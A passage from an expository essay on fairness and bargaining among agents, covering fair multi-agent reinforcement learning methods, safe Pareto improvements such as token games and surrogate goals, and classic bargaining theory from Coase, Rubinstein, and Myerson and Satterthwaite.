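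Sourbut and colleagues say they can use a welfare function without assuming that an agent such as a booking assistant has any welfare. Agents that find mutual gains must end up somewhere on the Pareto frontier, and one can describe that point by the weights in a welfare function that would select it, whether those weights come from instructions, market prices or accidents of training.

Calibration only copies the principals' own scales. Someone still has to decide how those scales compare, which is harder, and the principals may not help. The friend who prefers Stravinsky has no reason to report her assistant's inflated numbers, because they get her 2 instead of 1. Critch raises the same worry about a shared machine, whose owners may exaggerate how much its decisions affect them.

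### Training agents on fair welfare functions

A programmer can train learning agents to maximise a welfare function directly. Ordinary training changes a policy in the direction that raises expected reward. To raise welfare instead, the programmer multiplies each agent's contribution to the update by the rate at which welfare rises with that agent's expected return. Under alpha-fairness, this factor is the agent's expected return to the power $-\alpha$, so the agents with the lowest expected returns have the most influence. Another approach, inequity aversion, changes the agents' rewards.

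Zimmer and colleagues found in 2021 that only changing the agents' objective to a welfare function did not work very well. Agents that received mixed signals about their own reward and everyone else's could forget how to do their own task. Their method, SOTO, gives each agent two networks. The self-oriented network learns to earn the agent's own reward. The team-oriented network takes the first network's recommendations and information about how well the neighbours are doing as input, and learns to raise the welfare function. Agents mostly follow the self-oriented network early in training, and follow only the team-oriented network from the halfway point.

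One of their tests was Matthew Effect, a game in which ten characters collect resources and grow bigger and faster with each one, so the rich get richer. Agents trained using SOTO with Gini weights collected more in total, and more equally, than those trained using FEN, a 2019 method for fair learning. In another test, nine agents controlled the traffic lights of a three-by-three grid of junctions. Agents that each minimised the waiting time at their own junction did worse overall than lights on a fixed timer, and SOTO had the shortest waiting times. Zimmer and colleagues couldn't use alpha-fairness there because the rewards were negative.

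In *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) dropped the special architecture. Each of their agents learns separately, from its own observations, to raise a Gini welfare function. They tested this method in Matthew Effect and in a small grid world with three agents and random movements. In the grid world, it produced a higher total reward, less inequality and a better result for the worst-off agent than the alternatives, including SOTO and FEN. Both games are small, so the results don't show whether the method would still work with realistic numbers of agents.

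More recent results are less encouraging. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, with 100 runs each, on a scheduling game in which four agents share one server. If the server were always busy and the agents shared it equally, each would get 0.25. The paper also proposes a constraint that can be added to any method. It penalises inequality, and the penalty rises during training for as long as inequality exceeds a set limit.

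| Method | Server use | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent for itself | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| SOTO with Gini weights | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| FEN with the constraint | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| WQMIX (trains for the team's total) | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| WQMIX with the constraint | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

SOTO's agents trained on the Gini function, which is designed for fairness, but one agent took almost all the server time. With the weights that Zimmer and colleagues used (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16), this outcome scores about 0.06, while an equal division of the same server time scores 0.23. Even WQMIX, which left the server mostly idle, scores 0.07. SOTO's low score counts against the explanation given by Nguyen and colleagues, who blame the outcome on reducing welfare to a single number.

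One possible explanation is that training didn't find the maximum. Another is that a different agent seizes the server in each run. SOTO maximises the welfare of expected returns, which can be equal even if three of the agents get almost nothing in any given run. The averages in the table fit either explanation.

The constraint helped FEN a little, but the worst-off agent still got only a fifth of an equal share, and the difference from plain FEN was well within the variation between runs. For WQMIX, it more than doubled server use but made the division much less equal. Nguyen and colleagues report larger improvements on their own index of inequality. But as they first define it, the index would be zero if two agents split the server between them and the other two got nothing, so the agents' shares are a better guide.

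### What fairness costs

A natural measure of the loss from fairness is the share of the largest possible total that the agents give up. For the two companies, the largest total is 50. Maximising the product gives (30, 16), a loss of 8 per cent, and maximising the payoff of the worse-off company gives about (17.6, 17.6), a loss of 29 per cent.

Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar trade-off among agents that had to travel to a set of goals. They trained some agents on assignments that minimised the longest journey, with an extra reward for fairness, and others on assignments that minimised the total distance. The fair agents did 21 per cent better on a measure of how evenly they shared the travel, and 7 per cent worse on efficiency.

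Other experiments seem to show that pursuing fairness can increase total reward. Xu and colleagues trained agents on two social dilemmas. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, and in Common Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. The agents all maximised the same alpha-fair function and updated their policies one at a time, in random order. Xu and colleagues report that these agents earned a higher total reward and had fairer outcomes than agents trained by the same method to maximise the total.

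This can't be true of the best possible policies, since no policy has a higher total than the one that maximises it. The agents trained on the sum must not have reached the maximum. Fair objectives may help agents learn, perhaps because they keep every agent involved, but a better way of maximising the sum would remove this advantage. The 7 per cent that Aloor and colleagues found may also be partly due to how well each group learned.

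Theory gives some idea of how large the true cost can be. In 2011 Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis studied convex problems in which every agent has the same best possible payoff. With $n$ agents, maximising the product costs at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n} - 1}{n}$$

of the largest total, and maximising the worst-off agent's payoff costs at most

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

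These limits are about 9 and 11 per cent for two agents, and 47 and 67 per cent for ten. The companies can exceed the two-agent limits because their best payoffs, 50 and 20, are so different. Losses this large arise when helping a few agents takes a lot of resources. For example, if bringing one remote village up to the standard of the others would use most of a region's budget, a planner who considers only the worst-off will spend the money, while one who considers only the total benefit will give the village nothing.

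## Safe Pareto improvements: gains without agreeing on a division

A planner can decide whether to fund the remote village without anyone's consent, but agents with no authority above them must get each other's agreement. They may reject every proposed division, even when a fight would badly harm both of them. Some researchers therefore look for agreements that make the agents better off without settling who gets what.

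### Why a fair coin toss can fail

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. One compromise is to toss a fair coin to decide who has to swerve. This gives each driver an average payoff of 3 and rules out a crash.

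Whether the toss is an improvement depends on what would have happened without it. If a driver thinks that the other will swerve with probability $r$, she expects

$$5r - 9(1-r) = 14r - 9$$

from daring, which is more than 3 if $r$ is above 6/7. A driver who is 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve expects 3.6, so she turns down the toss. Both drivers can be that confident at once, and then they crash. A driver also has a reason to claim such confidence when she doesn't feel it, because it is an argument for a better deal.

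Binding commitments alone don't remove this obstacle. They would let the drivers make almost any efficient division an equilibrium (by results called folk theorems), but the drivers would still have to choose one.

### The definition and its two assumptions

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have been played, and makes someone better off in at least one case. We can guarantee this without predicting what the players will do if we know how their play in one game relates to their play in the other, and two assumptions supply that link.

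- Players never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that does worse than some other action whatever the other player does. Deleting such actions therefore doesn't change how they play. Deleting them until none are left produces the reduced game.
- Players play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if their actions can be matched up so that each player's payoffs in the new game are

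$$u_i' = m_i u_i + b_i, \qquad m_i > 0.$$

This is the formula for changing the unit and zero of a utility scale, but here the scale stays fixed and the outcomes change. If all of a player's payoffs rise by 1, she is better off but has the same reasons as before to prefer one action to another.

A new game is a safe Pareto improvement if its reduced form has the same structure as the original's, every outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart, and at least one outcome is better for someone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with three versions of Chicken. The first contains an extra action that is strictly dominated. Deleting that action gives the second version, which the players should play in the same way. The third has the same structure as the second, but every payoff $x$ becomes $2x+4$, which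 is better for both players in every cell. A friend choosing a game for both drivers could pick the third version without knowing who would swerve. An auction designer could reason in the same way when choosing rules.

Another, simpler kind of safe improvement needs only the assumption about dominated actions. If a single outcome is at least as good for everyone as anything that could happen by default, the players can agree to it. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, where the default is (1, 1). In Chicken, such an outcome would have to give both drivers 5, and none does.

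### Chicken with Concede

Now give player 2 a third action, Concede, which hands player 1 a payoff of 8 and leaves her with nothing:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always gets more by swerving (1 or 3) than by conceding. On the first assumption, she therefore never concedes, and the reduced game is ordinary Chicken. But the players' payoffs total 8 if she concedes, and no outcome of ordinary Chicken totals more than 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how the players can use the difference.

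Instead of playing directly, the players agree to play a token game. Each of them secretly writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a slip of paper, and they turn the slips over together. The slips mean nothing by themselves. What gives them meaning is that the players have bound themselves in advance to act in the real game, and to pay each other, in a way that depends on the slips:

| Player 1's slip, player 2's slip | Payoffs in Chicken | What the players must do | New payoffs |
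|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | (−9, −9) | Both dare with probability 5/12, and both swerve with probability 7/12 | (−2, −2) |
| Dare, Swerve | (5, 1) | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays her 3 | (5, 3) |
| Swerve, Dare | (1, 5) | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays her 5 | (3, 5) |
| Swerve, Swerve | (3, 3) | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays her 4 | (4, 4) |

The token game replaces every payoff $v$ in Chicken with $0.5v + 2.5$, so it has the same structure. In Chicken, a driver who dares instead of swerving gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. In the token game, she gains 1 or loses 5. The ratio is the same, so in both games daring is better only if she thinks the probability that the other will dare is below 1/6. A driver who would have dared in Chicken should therefore write "Dare" on her slip.

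Neither player is now worse off, whatever the two would have done. Two drivers who would have crashed get −2 instead of −9. A driver who is certain of winning expects 5 in either game, so she has no reason to refuse or to agree, but if she has any doubt, her expected payoff rises.

Removing the 5/12 chance of a crash could leave a driver worse off than she expected to be. Suppose the players instead agreed on (4, 4) when both slips say "Dare". Writing "Dare" would then give each player a higher payoff whatever the other wrote (4 rather than 3, or 5 rather than 4), so both would write it and get (4, 4). That is a good result by most standards, but a driver who had been counting on 5 would lose by it and wouldn't sign the agreement.

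### From delegates to token games

The idea first appeared in a short conference paper in 2021, and the full version followed in 2022. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagined two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert on their border. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. An army is always an advantage, so by default both countries raise one. If both also demand the desert, they go to war.

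The parliaments can't say how likely war is, because no accepted theory predicts which equilibrium the commissions would settle on, so they change the instructions instead. Each commission must go without an army, choosing only whether to demand the desert or refrain, and must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. This new game has the same structure as the old one, so the commissions should make the same demands as before, but if both demand the desert, nobody fights. Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other country giving the matching one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

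In some games, a single player can make the change. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always does better by stealing from the resource, so robot 2 controls it tightly, which slows both robots down. If robot 1's owner commits the robot not to steal, robot 2 can relax the controls.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, describes a similar device, the surrogate goal, in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Suppose a shopkeeper expects extortion. She builds an AI negotiator that treats smashing a worthless vase as slightly worse than burning her shop. An extortionist then does best by threatening the vase. The negotiator pays as often as it would have to save the shop, but when it refuses, the shopkeeper loses only a vase. Another device is simulated war,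 in which two sides that fail to agree accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting.

Both devices replace a bad outcome after the bargaining has failed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) works out how programs that can read each other's code could do this. Unlike the parliaments, its players have beliefs about what the other side will do, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two AI assistants must agree on one of three time slots for their principals to meet. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3), and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

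If each principal thinks the other's program will probably give way, both submit programs that insist on their favourite slot, and the meeting never happens. Before playing its default, a renegotiation program checks whether the other program also renegotiates, then works out what the two default programs would do against each other. If that result is inefficient and both programs specify the same Pareto improvement on it, they play the improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults. Two programs that insist on slots 1 and 2 by default could therefore end up at slot 3, with payoffs of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

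DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding such steps to her program if she is certain the other side won't punish her for it. If the programs don't name the same improvement, she gets what she would have got without the added steps.

It is hard to check what goals a commission or a piece of software has, and harder still when the people with a stake in the dispute make the decisions themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore develops token games, which use commitments that an outsider can verify by watching the game. A court can check whether the players did what the tokens required without knowing what they were thinking.

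Their example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each claims either the disputed part or the whole seaway, by sending its navy or by an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is strictly dominated, because if only one country does so the international outrage favours the other. The reduced game resembles Chicken, with payoffs of (2, 2) if both make announcements, (5, 0) or (0, 5) if only one sends its navy, and (−10, −10) if both do. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, they get (8, −1) or (−1, 8), which is a larger total than any in the reduced game. Lotteries that include these outcomes turn every payoff $v$ into $0.6v + 2$, without any payments. For example, (8, −1) with probability 2/3 and (−1, 8) with probability 1/3 gives (5, 2) in place of (5, 0). (The paper lists −5.5 for war in the token game. The formula gives −4,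 which the countries can reach with equal chances of war and of two announcements.)

The 2025 paper also considers players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and then act on that information directly, much as renegotiating programs do. In this setting, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever the reduced game contains an inefficient outcome. Ordinary Chicken meets this condition because the crash is inefficient.

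### Burning utility, payments and bets

Token games without payments often fail. An efficient outcome can't be improved, so the token game must leave its payoffs unchanged. The token game changes each of a player's payoffs $v$ to $mv + b$, with the same $m$ and $b$ throughout, and a linear function that leaves two different values unchanged leaves every value unchanged. So if the reduced game contains two different efficient payoff pairs, the token game can't change any payoffs. This rules out an improvement in ordinary Chicken, which has three such pairs.

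In the 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the players more ways to commit. One is to burn utility, which means a player destroys some or all of her own payoff. In one of their games, an outcome worth (4, 0) has to become (5, 0), because the structure allows player 1's payoffs to rise but not player 2's. No lottery over the game's outcomes gives exactly (5, 0), but the players can choose an outcome worth (5, 5) and have player 2 destroy all of her 5. She is no worse off than at (4, 0), and player 1 gains. In two-player games where a plain token game can't help, burning utility can benefit only one of the players.

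Payments do more. Take ordinary Chicken, but let player 1 get 6 instead of 5 when he alone dares:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 → −6, −9 | 6, 1 → 6, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 → 2, 5 | 3, 3 → 3.6, 3 |

No action is dominated here. The outcome (6, 1) has the largest total, 7, so it can't change. Player 2's payoff of 1 there lies between her worst and her best, so none of her payoffs can change either. Each payoff $v$ of player 1 can rise to $0.8v + 1.2$. The agreement is safe, and all of the gain goes to player 1, who already had the advantage.

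The payments in these examples also require that players can transfer utility one for one and always have enough to transfer. The method therefore relies on a common unit, which the Pareto criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

In symmetric Chicken, (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) all have the same total, so payments between the drivers can't help. But the drivers can bet with an outsider. Whatever the slips say, they choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay each other so that each ends up with the usual Chicken payoff for those slips. If both slips say "Dare", each driver has to end up with −9, or −18 together, so they owe the outsider the difference between 6 and −18, which is 24. In return, the outsider pays them in advance.

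Suppose everyone expects each slip to read "Dare" with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium. The promise is then worth $24 \times 1/36 = 2/3$. If the outsider pays that much, each driver's expected payoff rises from 8/3 to 3, the highest average the two can get. The cars never crash, but writing "Dare" is as risky for the drivers as before.

The bet is a safe improvement only for the drivers, since the outsider may lose money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also have to assume that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, that they don't learn the price until they have played, and that the outsider can't influence them. The last assumption is important because someone who collects 24 when both drivers dare has a reason to encourage them to dare. If no outsider will bet, two pairs of players in separate games can promise their surpluses to each other, so nobody needs to estimate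 probabilities.

### When safe improvements exist

The conditions for each kind of commitment compare the reduced game with the full game, including the dominated actions and any lotteries. The rows for plain token games and burning utility apply to two-player games.

| Commitment | When a safe Pareto improvement exists |
|---|---|
| Plain token game | Always if no outcome of the reduced game is efficient in the full game, sometimes if exactly one efficient payoff pair remains, and never if two or more do |
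| With burning utility | As above, but one remaining efficient pair is no obstacle if it gives some player her highest payoff in the reduced game and she could also get less |
| With payments | If no outcome of the reduced game has the largest total in the full game, or if some player gets the same payoff in all those that do, and this is her best or her worst payoff but not her only one |
| With an outside bettor | Unless all outcomes of the reduced game have the same total and no other outcome has a larger one |

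The last row assumes a bettor who considers every outcome of the reduced game possible and will pay something for any promise with a positive expected value.

To see how often these conditions hold, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, with between three and nine actions for each player and every payoff drawn independently from between 0 and 1. They looked for safe improvements of each kind, and checked whether both players could gain:

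| Commitment | Improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain, but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| New goals for delegates | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with burning utility | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

In 71 per cent of the games where payments help, they help only one player. The other has no reason of her own to sign. She could naturally ask for a share of the gain, but giving her one would change the structure of the game. Improvements that benefit both players exist in about 13 per cent of the games with payments and 8 per cent without.

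These frequencies also depend on how the games' payoffs are generated. Random payoffs have no pattern, while in a war or a strike the worst outcome for one side is usually terrible for the other too. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how many real disputes the methods could settle.

### Keeping a painful promise

All of these schemes need commitments that bind the players even when they would all prefer to break them. Suppose both drivers write "Dare" on their slips in Chicken with Concede. They have promised to run a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash, but both would now rather break the agreement and swerve, for payoffs of (3, 3). If they foresee breaking it, writing "Dare" is no longer dangerous, and the token game loses its structure.

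The 2025 paper suggests that courts or the players' reputations could enforce such commitments, and that public random numbers could decide the lotteries. Courts usually act because somebody complains, and here neither driver would. Reputation is more promising for players who expect to need many such agreements. The scheme with the outside bettor is odd, but it also helps with enforcement, because he is owed 24 and will insist on getting it.

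For program games, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume even more: that each program can read the other's code exactly, that every program finishes running, and that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. They call this framework idealised but think its lessons could carry over to smart contracts (agreements that software on a blockchain enforces) or to climate bills that bind one country only if others pass matching ones.

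### Would the players really play the same way?

If the assumption about structure fails, the improvement may not be safe. Suppose two cautious drivers would both have swerved in Chicken, for (3, 3). If they fear a payoff of −2 less than they feared −9, and forget that the reward for daring has also shrunk, both may write "Dare" and get (−2, −2) instead.

The usual defence is that the two games have the same equilibria and the same dominated actions, so any theory based only on payoffs must treat them alike. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this assumption very weak, which is true for ideally rational players. But people also respond to labels, habits and what they did last time, so they may treat a slip of paper differently from a car.

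The other assumption can fail too. People often cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, although cooperating is strictly dominated. If there were a real chance that player 2 would concede in Chicken with Concede, player 1 could get 8 by default, whereas the token game never gives him more than 5.

### Bargaining over which improvement to adopt

A game can have many safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. In Chicken with Concede, player 1 could propose a token game that raises all of his payoffs by 2 and leaves player 2's unchanged. This is safe, and it is feasible in every cell. Player 2 could propose the reverse. They would then have to bargain over how to divide the gain of 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer pointed out this difficulty in 2022 and named it the SPI selection problem.

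Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how serious this problem is in their random games, assuming that players consider all outcomes of the reduced game equally likely. When both players could gain but had different favourites, token games and payments gave a player on average only 9 per cent of her largest possible gain if the other's favourite prevailed. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each player got 62 per cent on average. The figures were 46 and 82 per cent when delegates were given new goals, so this method, which works least often, also causes the mildest disputes.

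DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a failure, and a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient point from the overlap. Choosing this rule is a pure coordination problem, because a player can adjust her set to compensate for any rule. They prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players are willing to announce sets that guarantee everyone at least the payoff from their own worst efficient outcome.

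In the Scheduling Game the efficient outcomes are (3, 1), (1, 3) and lotteries between them, so each player gets at least 1 in all of them. An insistent player can offer the other this much without weakening her own position, because the other could get it by giving in. If she offered more, the other would have a reason to hold out. Each program also makes its offer depend on the other program's set. Otherwise the rule might pick (1, 1) when the other side would have accepted something better.

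DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that this guarantee can't be raised in general. The payoff (1, 1) is a gain for two principals who would otherwise never have met, but it is still inefficient. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each of them 2 on average, but they would have to agree on a division to use it.

If the players can't agree on an improvement, they play the original game. They are then no worse off than before, but only if the prospect of renegotiation hasn't already changed their demands. Suppose both drivers in ordinary Chicken know that renegotiation will turn a crash into (1, 1). Daring now gives 1 if the other driver dares, the same as swerving, and 5 instead of 3 if the other swerves. Both drivers therefore have an incentive to dare, and a driver who would have got 5 because her opponent swerved now gets 1.

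The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. It expects that agents will accept a safe improvement only from partners who don't raise their demands because of it, and has two candidate tests. The first is whether an agent demands what it would have demanded if its partner had refused to take part. The second is whether it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its partner would refuse. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its partner takes part passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known its partner would refuse.

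Both tests depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which is hard for anyone else to verify. The group lists this as an open question, along with what happens if one agent commits before the other. It also warns that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make hasty commitments that rule out safe improvements later. Token games don't tempt agents to demand more, because a clash remains as bad as before relative to the other outcomes. For the same reason, they leave some of the damage in place.

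### An unfair division carries over

Suppose both drivers know that player 1 always dares and player 2 always swerves, perhaps because player 1 has a reputation for recklessness. They get (5, 1) in Chicken and (5, 3) in the token game, so all of the gain goes to player 2 and the gap between them narrows from 4 to 2. Another token game adds 1 to every Chicken payoff and gives them (6, 2), which leaves the gap at 4. Both token games are safe Pareto improvements, and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the other. Surrogate goals don't stop extortion either, since the shopkeeper's negotiator pays as often as it would have without the vase.

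The Center on Long-Term Risk counts it as an advantage that safe Pareto improvements leave agents' demands unchanged. Lowering demands for the sake of peace makes an agent easier to exploit, and raising them makes conflict more likely. A safe Pareto improvement avoids both effects, and agents with incompatible ideas of fairness can all accept it.

This is a good argument for adopting a safe improvement when the alternative is the original game, but a weaker one for not negotiating further. If Bobbesia would have given up the desert to avoid a war, it still gives up the desert under the new instructions, and Aliceland still gets all of the oil. Bobbesia would do no better by refusing the agreement, but it may reasonably want to talk about the oil as well.

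## Whether self-interested bargaining reaches efficient agreements

If Aliceland and Bobbesia are still willing to negotiate over the oil, they could continue until no Pareto improvement is left. According to the Coase theorem, a famous argument in economics, self-interested parties would do this if bargaining were free. This conclusion depends heavily on the theorem's conditions.

### The Coase theorem

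When a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the traditional remedy is to tax the factory or make it pay damages. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that the parties could also solve such problems by making a deal. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat crops worth 1 dollar a ton:

| Cattle in the herd | Total crop loss (tons) | Loss due to the last animal (tons) |
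|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

Suppose the first two animals are clearly worth keeping, and a third would earn the rancher 2 dollars but destroy 3 dollars' worth of crops. The efficient herd is then two. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he won't spend 3 dollars to earn 2. If he isn't liable, the farmer can pay him 2.50 dollars not to keep the third animal, which leaves each 50 cents better off than if he kept it. The herd is the same either way, but the farmer is 5.50 dollars worse off without liability, because he makes that payment and bears the 3 dollars of damage from the first two animals.

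*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) states the theorem in two parts. If agents are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will allocate resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. The allocation will also be the same whoever starts with the rights if, roughly, an extra dollar is worth the same to each agent however much money they have, and everyone can afford to pay what things are worth to them. A farmer with only 1 dollar, for instance, couldn't pay the rancher to give up the third animal, so the size of the herd would depend on who held the legal rights.

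The argument for the first part is that if an agreement left a Pareto improvement unused, nothing would stop the parties from agreeing to that as well. This argument is so short that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the theorem a tautology. Medema found dozens of versions of the theorem, many inconsistent with one another, and no generally accepted proof. Coase didn't set out to prove a theorem. He used free bargaining as a convenient fiction, and devoted about two thirds of the article to the real world, where making deals is costly.

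The argument also assumes that the farmer and the rancher will agree on a price. The farmer would pay up to 3 dollars and the rancher would accept anything above 2, and Coase left the exact price to their shrewdness as bargainers. He conceded that the rancher might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment, but treated such moves as preliminaries that wouldn't affect the final size of the herd.

### Alternating offers

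Rubinstein's 1982 model supplies the missing step by assuming that players value a share less the later they receive it. Two players divide a surplus of 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, he makes a proposal in the next round, and the players keep alternating without limit until one accepts. A share received one round later is worth $\delta_1$ times as much to player 1 and $\delta_2$ times as much to player 2, where both discount factors are between 0 and 1.

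Nash equilibrium predicts very little here, because a player can support any division by threatening to refuse anything less. Rubinstein therefore required a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response at every point the game could reach. This rules out threats a player wouldn't want to carry out.

Let $x$ be player 1's share when she proposes, and $y$ player 2's share when he does. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

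$$1 - x = \delta_2\, y, \qquad 1 - y = \delta_1\, x.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$x = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

If $\delta_1 = 0.9$ and $\delta_2 = 0.8$, player 1 gets $0.2/0.28$, or about 0.71.

Could there be other equilibria? Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a neat proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that there are none. Let $m$ be the least that player 1 can get in any equilibrium when she proposes first, and $N$ the most that player 2 can get when he does. Player 2 will accept anything above $\delta_2 N$, because he can't expect more by waiting, so $m \ge 1 - \delta_2 N$. Player 1 can refuse his proposals and get at least $m$ a round later, so $N \le 1 - \delta_1 m$. Together these give

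$$m \ge 1 - \delta_2(1 - \delta_1 m), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad m \ge \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

The same argument with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that she can't get more than this either.

The players agree immediately, so none of the surplus is lost, but how they split it depends on their patience. If player 1 were as impatient as player 2, her share would fall from 0.71 to 0.56. Going first also helps, since player 1 would get only 0.64 if player 2 made the first proposal. This advantage shrinks as the time between offers gets shorter, and player 1's share approaches $\rho_2/(\rho_1+\rho_2)$ no matter who starts, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the players' discount rates. In the example, this limit is about 0.68.

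Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this kind of haggling to Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the gains. In one of their two models, the players don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a probability $p$ that the talks collapse and leave them with $b = (b_1, b_2)$. Let $u$ be the payoffs that player 1 proposes and $v$ those that player 2 proposes. Each makes the other indifferent between accepting and taking the risk, so

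$$v_1 - b_1 = (1-p)(u_1 - b_1), \qquad u_2 - b_2 = (1-p)(v_2 - b_2).$$

It follows that

$$(u_1 - b_1)(u_2 - b_2) = (1-p)(u_1 - b_1)(v_2 - b_2) = (v_1 - b_1)(v_2 - b_2).$$

The two proposals therefore have the same product of gains. Both are on the Pareto frontier, and the point with the largest product lies between them. As $p$ approaches 0, the proposals converge, so they must converge on that point. When the players' incentive to agree is impatience instead, the limit is a weighted Nash solution that favours the more patient player.

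In the model, the effect of a fallback also depends on whether a player can use it while bargaining continues. The worker and employer from earlier produce 100 dollars a day together, and the employer could earn 40 with a machine instead. If he can run the machine while they argue, the 40 dollars belong in the disagreement point, and the worker gets 30. But if he can use the machine only by ending the talks for good, he has no reason to do so while bargaining offers him more. Two equally patient players would then split the 100 dollars almost evenly, and the machine would affect the split only if it earned more than about 50.

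Full information doesn't guarantee efficiency, however. If each round of talks costs both players the same fixed sum, at most a third of the surplus, some equilibria involve delay, which can persist even when offers become very frequent. When three players must all agree and their discount factors are at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* proves that patient and fully rational players can still waste time in talks where they also choose how to act while they disagree, as a union does when it decides whether to strike. They wait because anyone who tried to settle early would trigger a switch to an equilibrium that is worse for her.

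### Private information

In Rubinstein's model, the players know exactly how patient the other is and what an agreement is worth to each of them, but a buyer and a seller usually don't know these things about each other. A buyer who would pay 90 dollars for a bicycle has a reason to act as if she would pay only 60, and a seller who would accept 50 has a reason to hold out for 80. If both exaggerate, they may not trade.

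In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. Suppose that the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are independent, that each party knows only their own, and that their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. No procedure then has an equilibrium with all of these properties:

- The parties trade whenever $v$ is greater than $c$, and never when it is smaller.
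- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, given what they know about their own value or cost.
- Nobody outside the deal has to contribute money.

The reason is that people must profit from admitting that they are keen to trade, and the trade doesn't create enough to pay both of them. Let $v$ and $c$ each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value $s$ trades with probability $s$, because that is the probability that the seller's cost is lower. If her value rises slightly, she can act as before and keep the increase whenever she trades. Her expected gain must therefore rise at the rate $s$, and a buyer with value $v$ must expect at least

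$$\int_0^v s\, ds = \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

Averaged over all values of $v$, this is 1/6. By symmetry the seller also needs 1/6, for a total of 1/3. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6.

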